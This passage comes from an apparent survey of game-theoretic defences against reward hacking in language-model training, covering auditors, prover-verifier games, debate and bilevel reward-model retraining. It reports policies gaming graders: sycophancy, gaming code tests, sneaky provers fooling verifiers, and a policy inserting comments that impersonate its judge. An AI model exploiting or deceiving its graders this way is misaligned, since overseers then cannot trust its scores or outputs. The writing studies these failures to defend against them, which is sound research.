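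Whether this helps with the fluent wrong answer depends on the baseline. Suppose β = c = 1 and the reference policy gives both answers equally often. If the baseline consists of the responses that annotators preferred, it gives the wrong answer 75% of the time. Both terms then favor a 75% rate, so pessimism changes nothing. If the baseline consists of demonstrations that are always correct, the trained policy gives the wrong answer 37.5% of the time. The demonstrations thus raise true utility from 0.25 to 0.625.

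*Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization for Data-Efficient Alignment of Language Models* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the preference data the adversary. Its method, SGPO, is a zero-sum game in theory. The policy leads, and a follower then picks the distribution of preferences that the policy predicts worst. That distribution must stay within ε of the observed data in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to shift.

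Chu and colleagues prove that if the true preferences lie within distance ε, the policy's regret is at most proportional to ε. Regret here means how much worse the policy predicts preferences than the best possible policy, so the bound doesn't directly concern true utility. They also claim that when the true preferences are more than 2ε away, SGPO has a growing advantage over direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. This claim doesn't follow from their theorems as stated, because the bound on SGPO's regret applies only within distance ε.

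In a simplified version, 75% of the comparisons favor the wrong answer, and the adversary can reverse up to a fraction ε of all comparisons. With β = 1 and the same even reference policy, ordinary training gives the wrong answer 75% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the worst-case preference rate is 65%, and the policy gives the wrong answer 65% of the time. Once ε reaches 0.25, the policy stays at the reference policy's 50%. Pessimism can therefore stop a policy from following bad labels, but no larger ε makes it favor the correct answer, because the adversary could always leave the data as they are.

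Chu and colleagues started with 2,000 human-labeled comparisons, a thirtieth of their dataset's labels, and let the policy rank its own responses to further prompts. After three rounds, GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with a benchmark's reference responses. It preferred Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses 40.12% of the time and Mistral-7B's 35.82% of the time. These experiments test how many human labels the method needs, but they don't test exploitation. Adding the policy's own rankings also moves the center of the adversary's set toward the policy's biases.

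### When the two sides share an interest

Cooperation can work when the shared payoff is true utility and neither side can rewrite it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced such a game, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in 2016. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot learns about it from the human's actions, so the human has a reason to choose actions that reveal it.

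Suppose the safe response is worth 1 and the doubtful response is equally likely to be worth 3 or −2. The human knows which and can mark the doubtful response as good or bad without losing any payoff. If the human marks honestly and the policy follows the marks, each earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average. But there is also a Nash equilibrium in which the marks don't depend on the response's value and the policy ignores them. The policy always gives the safe response, both earn 1, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

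Commitment can matter even when the players have no conflict, because having one of them lead avoids the worse equilibrium. If the human commits to honest marks, the policy's best response is to follow them, and if the policy commits to following the marks, the human's best response is to mark honestly. In any game with a fully shared payoff, whoever leads can commit to its part of the best joint plan, and the follower's best response completes it.

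A learned reward model can't replace the human in this game because it doesn't have access to true utility. Systems that train it together with the policy therefore usually reward it for accuracy instead.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy and the reward model in turn on mathematics problems. The reward model scores the policy's solutions by comparing them with a reference answer, and the policy trains on those scores. For the reward model's update, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify picks out one of the policy's correct solutions, and an assistant language model alters it so that it ends in a wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the original higher.

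The checker suits this role because its approvals are reliable. On a test set, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were correct, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, or 63%, because it often failed to read answers in unfamiliar formats. The reward model can credit correct solutions that the checker misses.

The researchers trained two small models and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks:

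| Grader during training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper prints 38.91% for Qwen with the frozen reward model, which doesn't match its own figures.)

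Training rewards rose to nearly 1 with the frozen reward model while accuracy collapsed, whereas with Cooper, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. Cooper scored only half a point higher than the rule-based checker alone, so the experiment is much better evidence that updating the reward model prevents exploitation than that a learned grader beats a good rule.

The updates also left the reward model's accuracy on a standard test almost unchanged, at about 89.7%, so average accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit a reward model. The game is general-sum. Reference answers and the checker anchor the reward model, which limits the method to tasks where such checks exist.

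Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, went further and trained one model as both policy and reward model, or "player" and "referee". As referee, the model scores several responses to a question and is rewarded for how well its ranking agrees with labeled preferences. This agreement is measured by Kendall's τ, the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. As player, the model solves problems with checkable answers and responds to open-ended prompts, where it scores eight of its own responses and trains on those scores.

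The model grades its own responses, but raising all eight scores equally gains nothing because the training algorithm compares each response with the average of its group. The model also receives no reward for giving these scores. It learns to judge from the labeled preferences, which Lu and colleagues included partly to prevent the model from hacking its own reward. This is again a general-sum game, though the two roles share all their weights and so are hardly separate players.

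Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, URPO scored 44.84 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following judged by another language model, and averaged 35.66 on mathematics tests. Training with a separate reward model gave 42.24 and 32.66. Preference labels were essential to the model's ability to judge responses. On RewardBench, which tests that ability, it scored only 62.39 when Lu and colleagues left out the preference data, but 84.70 when they used preferences and open-ended prompts without reasoning problems. The paper's best-known figure, a RewardBench score of 85.15, comes from a run without open-ended prompts, in which the model never graded itself.

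### Adding an opponent to a fixed reward model

Other researchers keep the original reward model and add an opponent that looks for signs of exploitation. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a "Hacker" and an "Auditor" around a frozen reward model. The Hacker is a policy that seeks high scores without being caught. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker maximizes

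E[r(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)] − β · KL(Hacker ‖ reference policy)

The Auditor's payoff is its accuracy in separating genuine responses from exploits. The Auditor and the Hacker have opposing goals on detection, but the game isn't zero-sum, because the Hacker's payoff also depends on the reward and the KL penalty.

The Auditor needs examples of genuine responses and exploits. The genuine examples are responses that annotators preferred and that also passed a check against task-specific measures. Beigi and colleagues treat a Hacker response as an exploit if it scores above the preferred response and its activations differ from the rejected response's in an unusual direction. They judge this direction against the vector from the rejected to the preferred response's activations, which represents the usual direction of improvement in the reward model.

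In a second stage, they freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward r · A^γ, where a larger γ cuts suspicious scores more severely. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with confidence 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with confidence 0.21 keeps 4%.

Multiplication makes sense only for positive scores, however. With γ = 1, an exploit that scores −2 with A = 0.1 ends up at −0.2, above a genuine response that scores −1 with A = 0.9 and ends up at −0.9. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so developers have to choose one before using the Auditor this way.

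For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Gaming of code tests | Code solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
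| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The Auditor nearly eliminated the increase in sycophancy with little loss of helpfulness. It also reduced the gaming of tests by two-thirds, but the rate was still almost five times what it had been before reinforcement learning. The final policy trains against a frozen grader, so it can exploit whatever the Hacker didn't find. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Hacker applied more pressure than normal training does. They acknowledge that their method may miss failures caused by the preference data themselves and exploits that resemble real improvements.

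Exploits also spread between tasks. After a Hacker trained only on gaming code tests, its sycophancy rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection spread less reliably, since Auditors trained on either sycophancy or excessive length were good at detecting the other but little better than chance at spotting exploits in code.

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) brought back the GAN discriminator for a similar purpose in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*. Their policy plays chords to accompany a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Reward models score how well the chords fit the melody, and policies trained on these scores learn to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything. One musician complained that such a system "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

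The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in human songs. If D is its estimate that a sequence comes from a human song, the policy receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D). A sequence with D = 0.1 receives 0.11 and one with D = 0.9 receives 2.30, so repetitive chords earn little extra reward once the discriminator recognizes them. The researchers update the discriminator only when the policy's recent average extra reward exceeds 1, which keeps the discriminator from becoming too strong for the policy to learn from.

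This extra reward is almost exactly zero-sum, since the policy gains what the discriminator loses on the policy's own sequences. The whole game is not zero-sum, because the policy is also rewarded for fitting the melody. The policy gets little total reward for copying the style of human songs if its chords clash with the melody, and less for chords that fit if no human would play them. Combining the rewards also makes the policy less limited by the human songs than pure imitation would, because it can depart from them if the gain in harmony is large enough.

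In simulations, removing the discriminator preserved harmony but reduced variety, even with the KL penalty and a bonus for randomness. Wu and colleagues, who presented the study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, also had 12 experienced musicians play with three systems. The system trained with the discriminator had the highest average ratings on all three questions. Its lead over an earlier system trained without a discriminator was statistically significant for how quickly the system adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had.

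The discriminator compares the policy's chords with those in human songs, but it doesn't take the melody as input. Only the fixed reward models score how well the chords fit the melody, so the policy can still exploit those models' errors as long as its chords sound human on their own.

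## Provers, verifiers and debaters: choosing the order of moves, 2018 to 2026

In a *prover-verifier game*, the policy is the prover and the grader is the verifier. The prover argues for an answer and earns a reward when the verifier accepts it. The verifier earns a reward for accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, so training it requires answers labelled as correct or wrong. The verifier is usually the weaker model, unable to solve the problem alone but perhaps able to check a solution. Both players gain when the verifier accepts a correct answer, but only the prover gains when the verifier accepts a wrong one, so the game is general-sum.

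The theory of interactive proofs has two standards for a verifier:

- It is *complete* if some prover can get it to accept every true claim.
- It is *sound* if no prover can get it to accept a false claim.

A verifier can be sound simply by rejecting everything. One that is also complete protects against reward exploitation at the optimum, because the highest possible acceptance rate is then 100%, and a policy that reaches it gives only correct answers. This is a weaker guarantee than Skalse and colleagues' unhackability. A policy that always answers correctly but never supplies a proof is never accepted, while one that proves half its answers and gets the rest wrong is accepted half the time. Moving from the first to the second raises the score and lowers accuracy, even though the verifier is sound.

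Soundness holds against every possible prover, including those absent from the verifier's training. Unlike a GAN discriminator, a sound verifier therefore stays safe after developers freeze it.

### The smallest game in three orders

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, asked which order of moves produces complete and sound verifiers. A move here is the choice of a strategy, such as a network's weights. Whichever player moves first, the prover always sends its message before the verifier decides.

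In their smallest example, a claim is true or false with equal probability. The prover knows which, the verifier doesn't, and the prover always argues that the claim is true. The prover can be informative, sending 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, or blank, always sending 2. Neither kind of prover can send 1 for a false claim, so a 1 proves that the claim is true. The verifier can accept only the message 1, accept everything, reject everything, or mix these rules. If the verifier accepts with probability a, the prover's loss is −log₂ a. The verifier's loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right verdict.

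When the prover moves first and commits to being informative, the verifier learns to accept only 1 and rejects every false claim with certainty, which makes the prover's average loss infinite. If the prover instead commits to blank messages, the verifier can do no better than accept half the time, and the prover's loss is 1. The prover therefore sends nothing useful, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

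When the verifier moves first, it commits to accepting only 1, and the prover does best by proving the claims it can prove. Strictly, the prover's loss is infinite whether its messages are informative or blank, because some claims are certain to fail. The tie breaks if the verifier instead accepts 1 with probability 0.99 and other messages with probability 0.01. The prover's loss is then 3.33 when it is informative and 6.64 when it is blank, and the verifier's loss is only about 0.01.

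When the prover and verifier move simultaneously, the informative prover and the verifier that accepts only 1 form a Nash equilibrium. The blank prover and a verifier that accepts everything half the time also form one, because neither gains by changing strategy alone.

The equilibrium in which the verifier leads is thus also a Nash equilibrium, and leading only selects the good one. The verifier already has the lowest possible loss, so it can't gain by breaking its commitment, whereas the leading grader in the inspection game could gain by dropping its strict checks.

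Anil and colleagues proved that these results hold generally when a complete and sound verifier exists. They also varied when the players see the problem. If the verifier sees the problem before choosing its strategy, it can ignore the prover and always give that problem's right answer. Only two of the eight orderings they compared guarantee a complete and sound protocol at equilibrium, and in both the verifier chooses its strategy before the prover does and before the problem is revealed.

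The failure of the prover-first game depends on rewarding the prover by the logarithm of the verifier's acceptance probability. Half of all claims are true, so a verifier that estimates probabilities correctly accepts half the time on average, whatever the prover does. A prover rewarded by its average acceptance rate would therefore be indifferent between informing the verifier and keeping it uncertain. The logarithm penalizes certain rejection so heavily that the prover prefers to keep the verifier uncertain. Policies usually train on average scores, so moving first would leave them indifferent between being clear and being obscure.

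The bad Nash equilibrium is fragile because the prover gains by sending the message 1 if the verifier gives it even slightly more credit than the others. For a version of the example with more messages, Anil and colleagues proved that gradient training of both players reaches the good protocol. Their proof assumes the verifier learns much faster than the prover, and in a GAN the slower player would be the leader. But the prover's gradient ignores how the verifier will respond, and outside zero-sum games this can change where training converges. When they included that response in the prover's gradient, training converged to blank messages.

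### Attacking a frozen verifier

Anil and colleagues trained both players by alternating updates, because the gradients needed for a true leader take a lot of computation. They then froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by optimizing the messages directly. These attacks test soundness more directly than training accuracy does, since a verifier can score well just by recognizing patterns in its training partner's messages.

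One task used 10 × 10 images, each containing a single plus sign in one of two colors. The verifier had to name the color but could examine only parts of the image, and the prover could send a message indicating where to look. After adversarial training, the verifier accepted all true claims and rejected all false ones from the retrained prover and 99% of those backed by optimized messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under both attacks. The paper's text and column headings call these rejection rates precision, but the table captions call them specificity, which must be correct because precision cannot be zero when recall is perfect. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from four training runs, so the 99% is optimistic.

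### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models, using the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A single prover played both a helpful role, in which it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky role, in which it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier.

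In each round, the researchers first trained a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using samples from the provers of all earlier rounds, and then trained a fresh prover against that verifier. The reward that worked best gave −1 to any solution with a below-average verifier score. A solution that scored above average received the difference between its score and the average if its correctness matched the prover's role, and the negative of that difference if it didn't.

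Kirchner and colleagues proved that an equilibrium led by the verifier is equivalent to perfect completeness and soundness if the prover can be any deterministic function. Their training only approximates such an equilibrium, because the verifiers learned from previous provers instead of anticipating the next one, as a true leader would.

Verifiers smaller than the prover became harder to fool. Those pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three kinds of attack after the first round, for all 8,000 training steps that the researchers tried. Two of the attacks could still break verifiers a tenth of that size until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

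Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to judge solutions within 45 seconds. Training for correct answers alone gave the highest accuracy on the problems but made the solutions hard for people to check. Training with the game produced solutions as easy to check as the starting model's, and accuracy was still well above that model's, though lower than with training for correct answers alone. The researchers call this lost accuracy a legibility tax. People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on, but the researchers warn that this part of the study had design flaws.

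Both roles and the verifier used the correct answers throughout, so the study shows that a game can make labeled solutions easier to check, but not whether the game would control a policy on problems that nobody can label.

### Longer conversations and imperfect proofs

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) generalized the game to allow several rounds of messages, several provers, and verifiers that make mistakes. Interaction lets a weak verifier ask questions. For example, to check whether two graphs have the same structure, it can pick a random point in one and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. A prover that sends only one message, before any question, can't respond to that choice.

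Let c be the verifier's highest error rate on any true claim and s its highest error rate on any false claim, whatever the prover does. Hammond and Adam-Day call a system *valid* if c + s < 1. They showed that Anil and colleagues' result no longer holds once s can be positive. A verifier-led equilibrium of the original game may then be invalid, and a valid system may not be an equilibrium. One reason is that the original losses are averages, so a verifier can accept errors on rare problems to do well on common ones.

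Their replacement uses the worst cases, with the prover minimizing c − s and the verifier minimizing c + s. Whenever a valid system exists, the valid systems are exactly the approximate Stackelberg equilibria with the verifier as leader. The prover's tolerance is 1 minus the lowest total error that any valid system achieves, so if that error is 0.1, the prover can fall short of its best response by almost 0.9.

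Validity is also a weak standard. A verifier that accepts every true claim at least 70% of the time and every false claim at most 60% of the time is valid, since c + s = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. If used to train a policy, it would often reward wrong answers. In theory, running the conversation 1,000 times with fresh randomness and accepting the claim if more than 65% of the runs accept it brings both errors below 1%. But this requires the 70% and 60% bounds to hold for every claim and every prover, which an average over test problems can't establish.

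In one experiment, GPT-4o acted as prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as verifier. The verifier had to decide whether a program met its specification, and half the programs contained a subtle bug. Multi-round protocols with one or two cooperating provers improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone, a larger gain than from the single-message game or a debate between opposing provers. The training did not use the Stackelberg methods recommended in the theory, so the gains come from the conversation and the labels rather than from the verifier committing to a strategy.

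### Debate, and why the prover leads in one version

Debate uses an opponent in place of labeled answers. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge in a zero-sum game. In theory, with optimal play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The same judge, judging answers directly, could settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short, checkable proofs. In an early test, competing agents raised the accuracy of a classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit from 59.4% to 88.9%.

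However, optimal play can require an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with exponentially many. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Shorter debates focus on one disputed step after another, but they let a dishonest debater split an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

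*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses this *obfuscated arguments problem* by changing the opponent's role. The prover divides its claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither player can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover no longer benefits from hiding an error where nobody can find it.

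The solution is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads. A prover that is always honest can commit first because it wins against any estimator, however powerful. A dishonest prover faces an estimator whose computing budget is not much larger than its own. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct this estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which they can do only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The game is zero-sum, so the order of moves would not affect its value if computation were unlimited, but it matters here because the follower's budget depends on the leader.

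This is consistent with the case for letting the verifier lead. The rules of the debate and the human verdicts that decide it are fixed before either player chooses a strategy, so the grading system as a whole still moves first.

An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Suppose a claim requires all of 20 independent subclaims to be true. An estimator that puts each at 97% instead of 100% makes an error too small for the prover to pin down, yet the claim's probability drops to 54%. If any ten of the subclaims were enough, the same error would barely matter. When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects some correct answers but remains sound on average. (An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by redefining stability.)

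The theorem also assumes that problems can be broken down recursively, that short proofs exist for both "yes" and "no" answers, and that human judgment is right about the small claims at the end. The game therefore gets its ground truth from those final judgments instead of from a label for the whole answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists further conditions for trusting a system trained this way. Training must explore enough strategies for the agent to become good at the game, winning must require honesty, and the agent must stay honest throughout deployment, which the sketch ensures through continued training.

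### Debate training with a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate at Google DeepMind on difficult mathematics problems. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen. In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, and its reward, r, was the fraction of eight judge votes that accepted its final answer. In the debate, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution, argued against it before the judge voted, and earned 1 − r. Neither condition used the correct answers in training.

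The researchers did use the answers to measure reward hacking, which they defined as a decline in the Matthews correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the truth. From the numbers of correct answers accepted (TP) and rejected (FN) and of wrong answers accepted (FP) and rejected (TN), it is

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of them and 15 of the 30 wrong ones. The policy's average reward is 0.80 and the MCC is 0.49. If the policy becomes more persuasive but not more accurate, so that the judge accepts 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.96 and the MCC falls to 0.20.

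| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Correct answers used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | No |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | No |
| Automatic answer checker | 77.3% | Yes |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer checker. More important, accuracy stayed near its peak, while in the baseline it fell as the reward kept rising. The baseline policy learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Late in debate training, these tricks were absent, although the policy still took shortcuts.

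Some of the delay in hacking may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent half of each batch on the critic. The comparison also rests on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer checker. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate certainty about which method has the higher peak, because the statistics count several solutions to the same problem as independent.

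The critic could also exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain subtle errors. Prompts that told the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since it was rewarded only for defeating them. Kenton and colleagues believe debaters will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy while the critic increasingly misled the judge.

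### What the order is worth without good labels

The smallest prover-verifier game can separate the effect of move order from that of labels. If annotators wrongly mark three out of four false claims as true, a verifier that leads still gets informative messages, but it learns to accept a false claim 75% of the time. If the prover leads under the same labels, it again sends blank messages, and the verifier accepts each claim with probability 87.5%, the share of claims that the annotators marked as true.

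| How often the verifier accepts false claims | Verifier leads | Prover leads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | almost never | 50% |
| Three in four false claims marked true | 75% | 87.5% |

Having the verifier lead instead of the prover adds 50 percentage points when the labels are correct and 12.5 when they are bad. Correct labels add 75 points if the verifier leads and 37.5 if the prover leads. The exact figures are specific to this example, but they illustrate why the theorems need both a leading verifier and correct labels. Leading lets a verifier get the information it needs to satisfy its labels, so if the labels are wrong, it rewards the wrong answers.

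The DeepMind baseline is a practical case of a grader that leads without labels. Its judge was fixed before training, yet the policy exploited it. Adding a critic helped without any change to the judge. The timing between policy and critic mattered, since preliminary runs with frozen critics did no better than the baseline. The critic has to keep learning to expose the policy's new ways of exploiting the judge.

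Correct labels also have to reach the model whose verdict sets the reward. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic on solutions from a frozen policy, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded the critic for getting a frozen judge to give the right verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

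## Who leads when a reward model is retrained, 2020 to 2026

When a policy exploits its reward model, developers often collect new judgments of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model on them. Researchers call this repeated cycle iterative RLHF. The two training problems depend on each other because the reward model's scores shape the policy and the policy's responses become the reward model's data. The leader in this game is the side whose training accounts for how the other will change. In ordinary practice, neither side's training does this.

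### World models and ranking games

Robotics has a similar loop. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies trained inside a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions. The policy π maximizes J(π, M), its total reward inside the world model M. The world model minimizes ℓ(M, π), its prediction error on real data that π collects. A policy can score well inside the model by taking actions whose results the model predicts wrongly.

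Let M\*(π) be the model that best fits π's data, and π\*(M) the policy that does best inside M. The two orders of play give two nested problems:

- policy leads: maximize J(π, M\*(π)) over π
- model leads: minimize ℓ(M, π\*(M)) over M

Earlier methods either changed the policy cautiously between refits of the model or let it change freely and kept the data from all earlier policies. Rajeswaran and colleagues interpret these as two ways of solving the same game, with the policy leading in the cautious methods and the model leading in those that accumulate data. Their versions of both needed less data than earlier methods on simulated control tasks, including manipulation with a robotic hand. When the two players learned simultaneously, learning was slow if both took small steps and unstable if both made full best responses.

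Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the policy at an approximate Nash equilibrium is nearly optimal in the real world, up to a term that measures how badly the model predicts the situations the best policy would reach. That term can be large, because a model without data from those situations may wrongly predict that they are bad, and then neither player gains by changing strategy.

A policy that actually led would avoid this problem. Suppose a model refitted to any policy's data predicts that policy's total reward to within ε. The leader picks the policy with the highest refitted prediction. That prediction can be at most ε too high, and the prediction for the best policy at most ε too low, so the leader's choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε. But an exact solution would require refitting the model for every candidate policy. The practical algorithms refit it only for the current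 policy and leave out the derivative of the model's response to changes in the policy.

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, applied the same two orders to a policy and a learned reward R. The reward's data are rankings of behavior, such as "the expert's behavior ranks above the learner's". Its loss pulls the reward of lower-ranked behavior toward 0 and that of higher-ranked behavior toward a constant k:

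L = E_lower[R²] + E_higher[(R − k)²]

If the only ranking puts the expert above the learner, the best reward for a behavior is k · p/(p + g), where p is how often the expert shows it and g is how often the learner does. This reward is k times the GAN discriminator's best response, and it is the same for every behavior once the learner matches the expert. Developers can add human preferences between imperfect behaviors, which demonstrations alone cannot supply.

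The method outperformed earlier ones on several simulated tasks in which the learner had recordings of the expert's movements but not its actions. With only a few such recordings, it also learned to reorient a pen in a robotic hand, which none of the earlier methods tested could do. Sikchi and colleagues report that the policy-led and reward-led versions have complementary strengths when the environment changes.

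### Reward models that anticipate the policy

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, put the reward model first in RLHF. Let ν be the reward model's weights and θ the policy's. The nested problem is

- upper level: choose ν to maximize G(ν) = E[log P_ν(label)], where both behaviors in each labeled pair come from the policy θ\*(ν)
- lower level: θ\*(ν) maximizes V(ν, θ), the policy's expected reward under r_ν

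P_ν is the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Ordinary retraining maximizes the same likelihood but treats the pairs as fixed data. Changing ν also changes the policy and therefore the pairs, so the full gradient has two parts:

dG/dν = E[∇_ν log P_ν(label)] + E[log P_ν(label) · ∇_ν log π_θ\*(ν)(pair)]

The second part requires the derivative of the policy's response. At the lower-level optimum, ∂V/∂θ = 0. Differentiating that condition with respect to ν gives

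dθ\*/dν = −[∂²V/∂θ²]⁻¹ · ∂²V/∂θ∂ν

The Hessian matrix ∂²V/∂θ² has one entry for every pair of policy weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a policy with a billion weights. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a stationary point of G at a rate of 1/T over T rounds. The proof assumes that the lower-level problem has a unique solution and that the second derivatives are available without sampling error.

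PARL was tested on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door and press a button. Simulated teachers compared pairs of movements according to a known reward, with some deliberate mistakes. Averaged over five runs, PARL performed nearly as well as training on the true reward and needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. After half a million steps, the robot trained with PARL opened the door, while the one trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck.

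Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid second derivatives by merging the two levels into one problem. If f is the reward model's loss, they minimize

f(ν, θ) + λ · [max over θ′ of V(ν, θ′) − V(ν, θ)]

The bracketed term is the policy's deviation gain under the current reward. A large λ keeps this gain small, so the policy stays close to a best response. Keeping the gain below δ requires a λ proportional to 1/δ, while a second penalty, built from the Bellman equation, requires a λ proportional only to 1/√δ. The algorithm uses only first derivatives, but each step still requires a nearly optimal policy for the current reward.

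Shen and colleagues also allow a KL penalty on the policy. With this penalty, the substitution used in pessimistic training gives the direct preference optimization loss for single responses, except that the comparisons come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset.

In both papers the reward model's payoff is its fit to comparisons of its own policy's responses, so a reward model that leads can gain by making the policy less accurate. Suppose a response is either right or wrong, annotators prefer the right one 90% of the time, and pairs of equal quality are labeled at random. The reference policy gives right and wrong responses equally often, and the KL coefficient is 1. Ordinary retraining fits a score gap of ln 9 between right and wrong responses, and the policy answers correctly 90% of the time. A reward model that leads does better with a gap of about 1.1, at which the policy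 answers correctly only 75% of the time. The share of pairs with one right and one wrong response then rises from 18% to 37.5%. Labels for those pairs are easier to predict, so the reward model's average loss falls from 0.627 to 0.582.

A perfect policy would give this reward model the least useful training data, because all its responses would be equally good and every label would be random. PARL's robot experiments show no sign of this problem.

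### The policy gradient with a term for retraining

Jacob Makar-Limanov and colleagues reversed the order in 2024 with STA-RLHF, in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe its nested gradient method as heuristic, and they derive the leader's gradient explicitly. Let φ be the reward model's weights, L(θ, φ) its loss on the policy's responses, and J(θ, φ) the policy's average score minus its KL penalty. The leader maximizes

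F(θ) = J(θ, φ\*(θ)), where φ\*(θ) minimizes L(θ, φ)

The leader's gradient has the same form as in Fiez and colleagues' training method for GANs:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · dφ\*/dθ

dφ\*/dθ = −[∂²L/∂φ²]⁻¹ · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

The first term in dF/dθ is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* term. In a zero-sum game it would be zero, because the reward model's best response makes ∂J/∂φ zero. Here the reward model minimizes prediction error, so the term is generally nonzero.

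They then rewrite it as a bonus for each response. Training with the full gradient is the same as ordinary training on the *effective reward*

r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y), with I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x, y)

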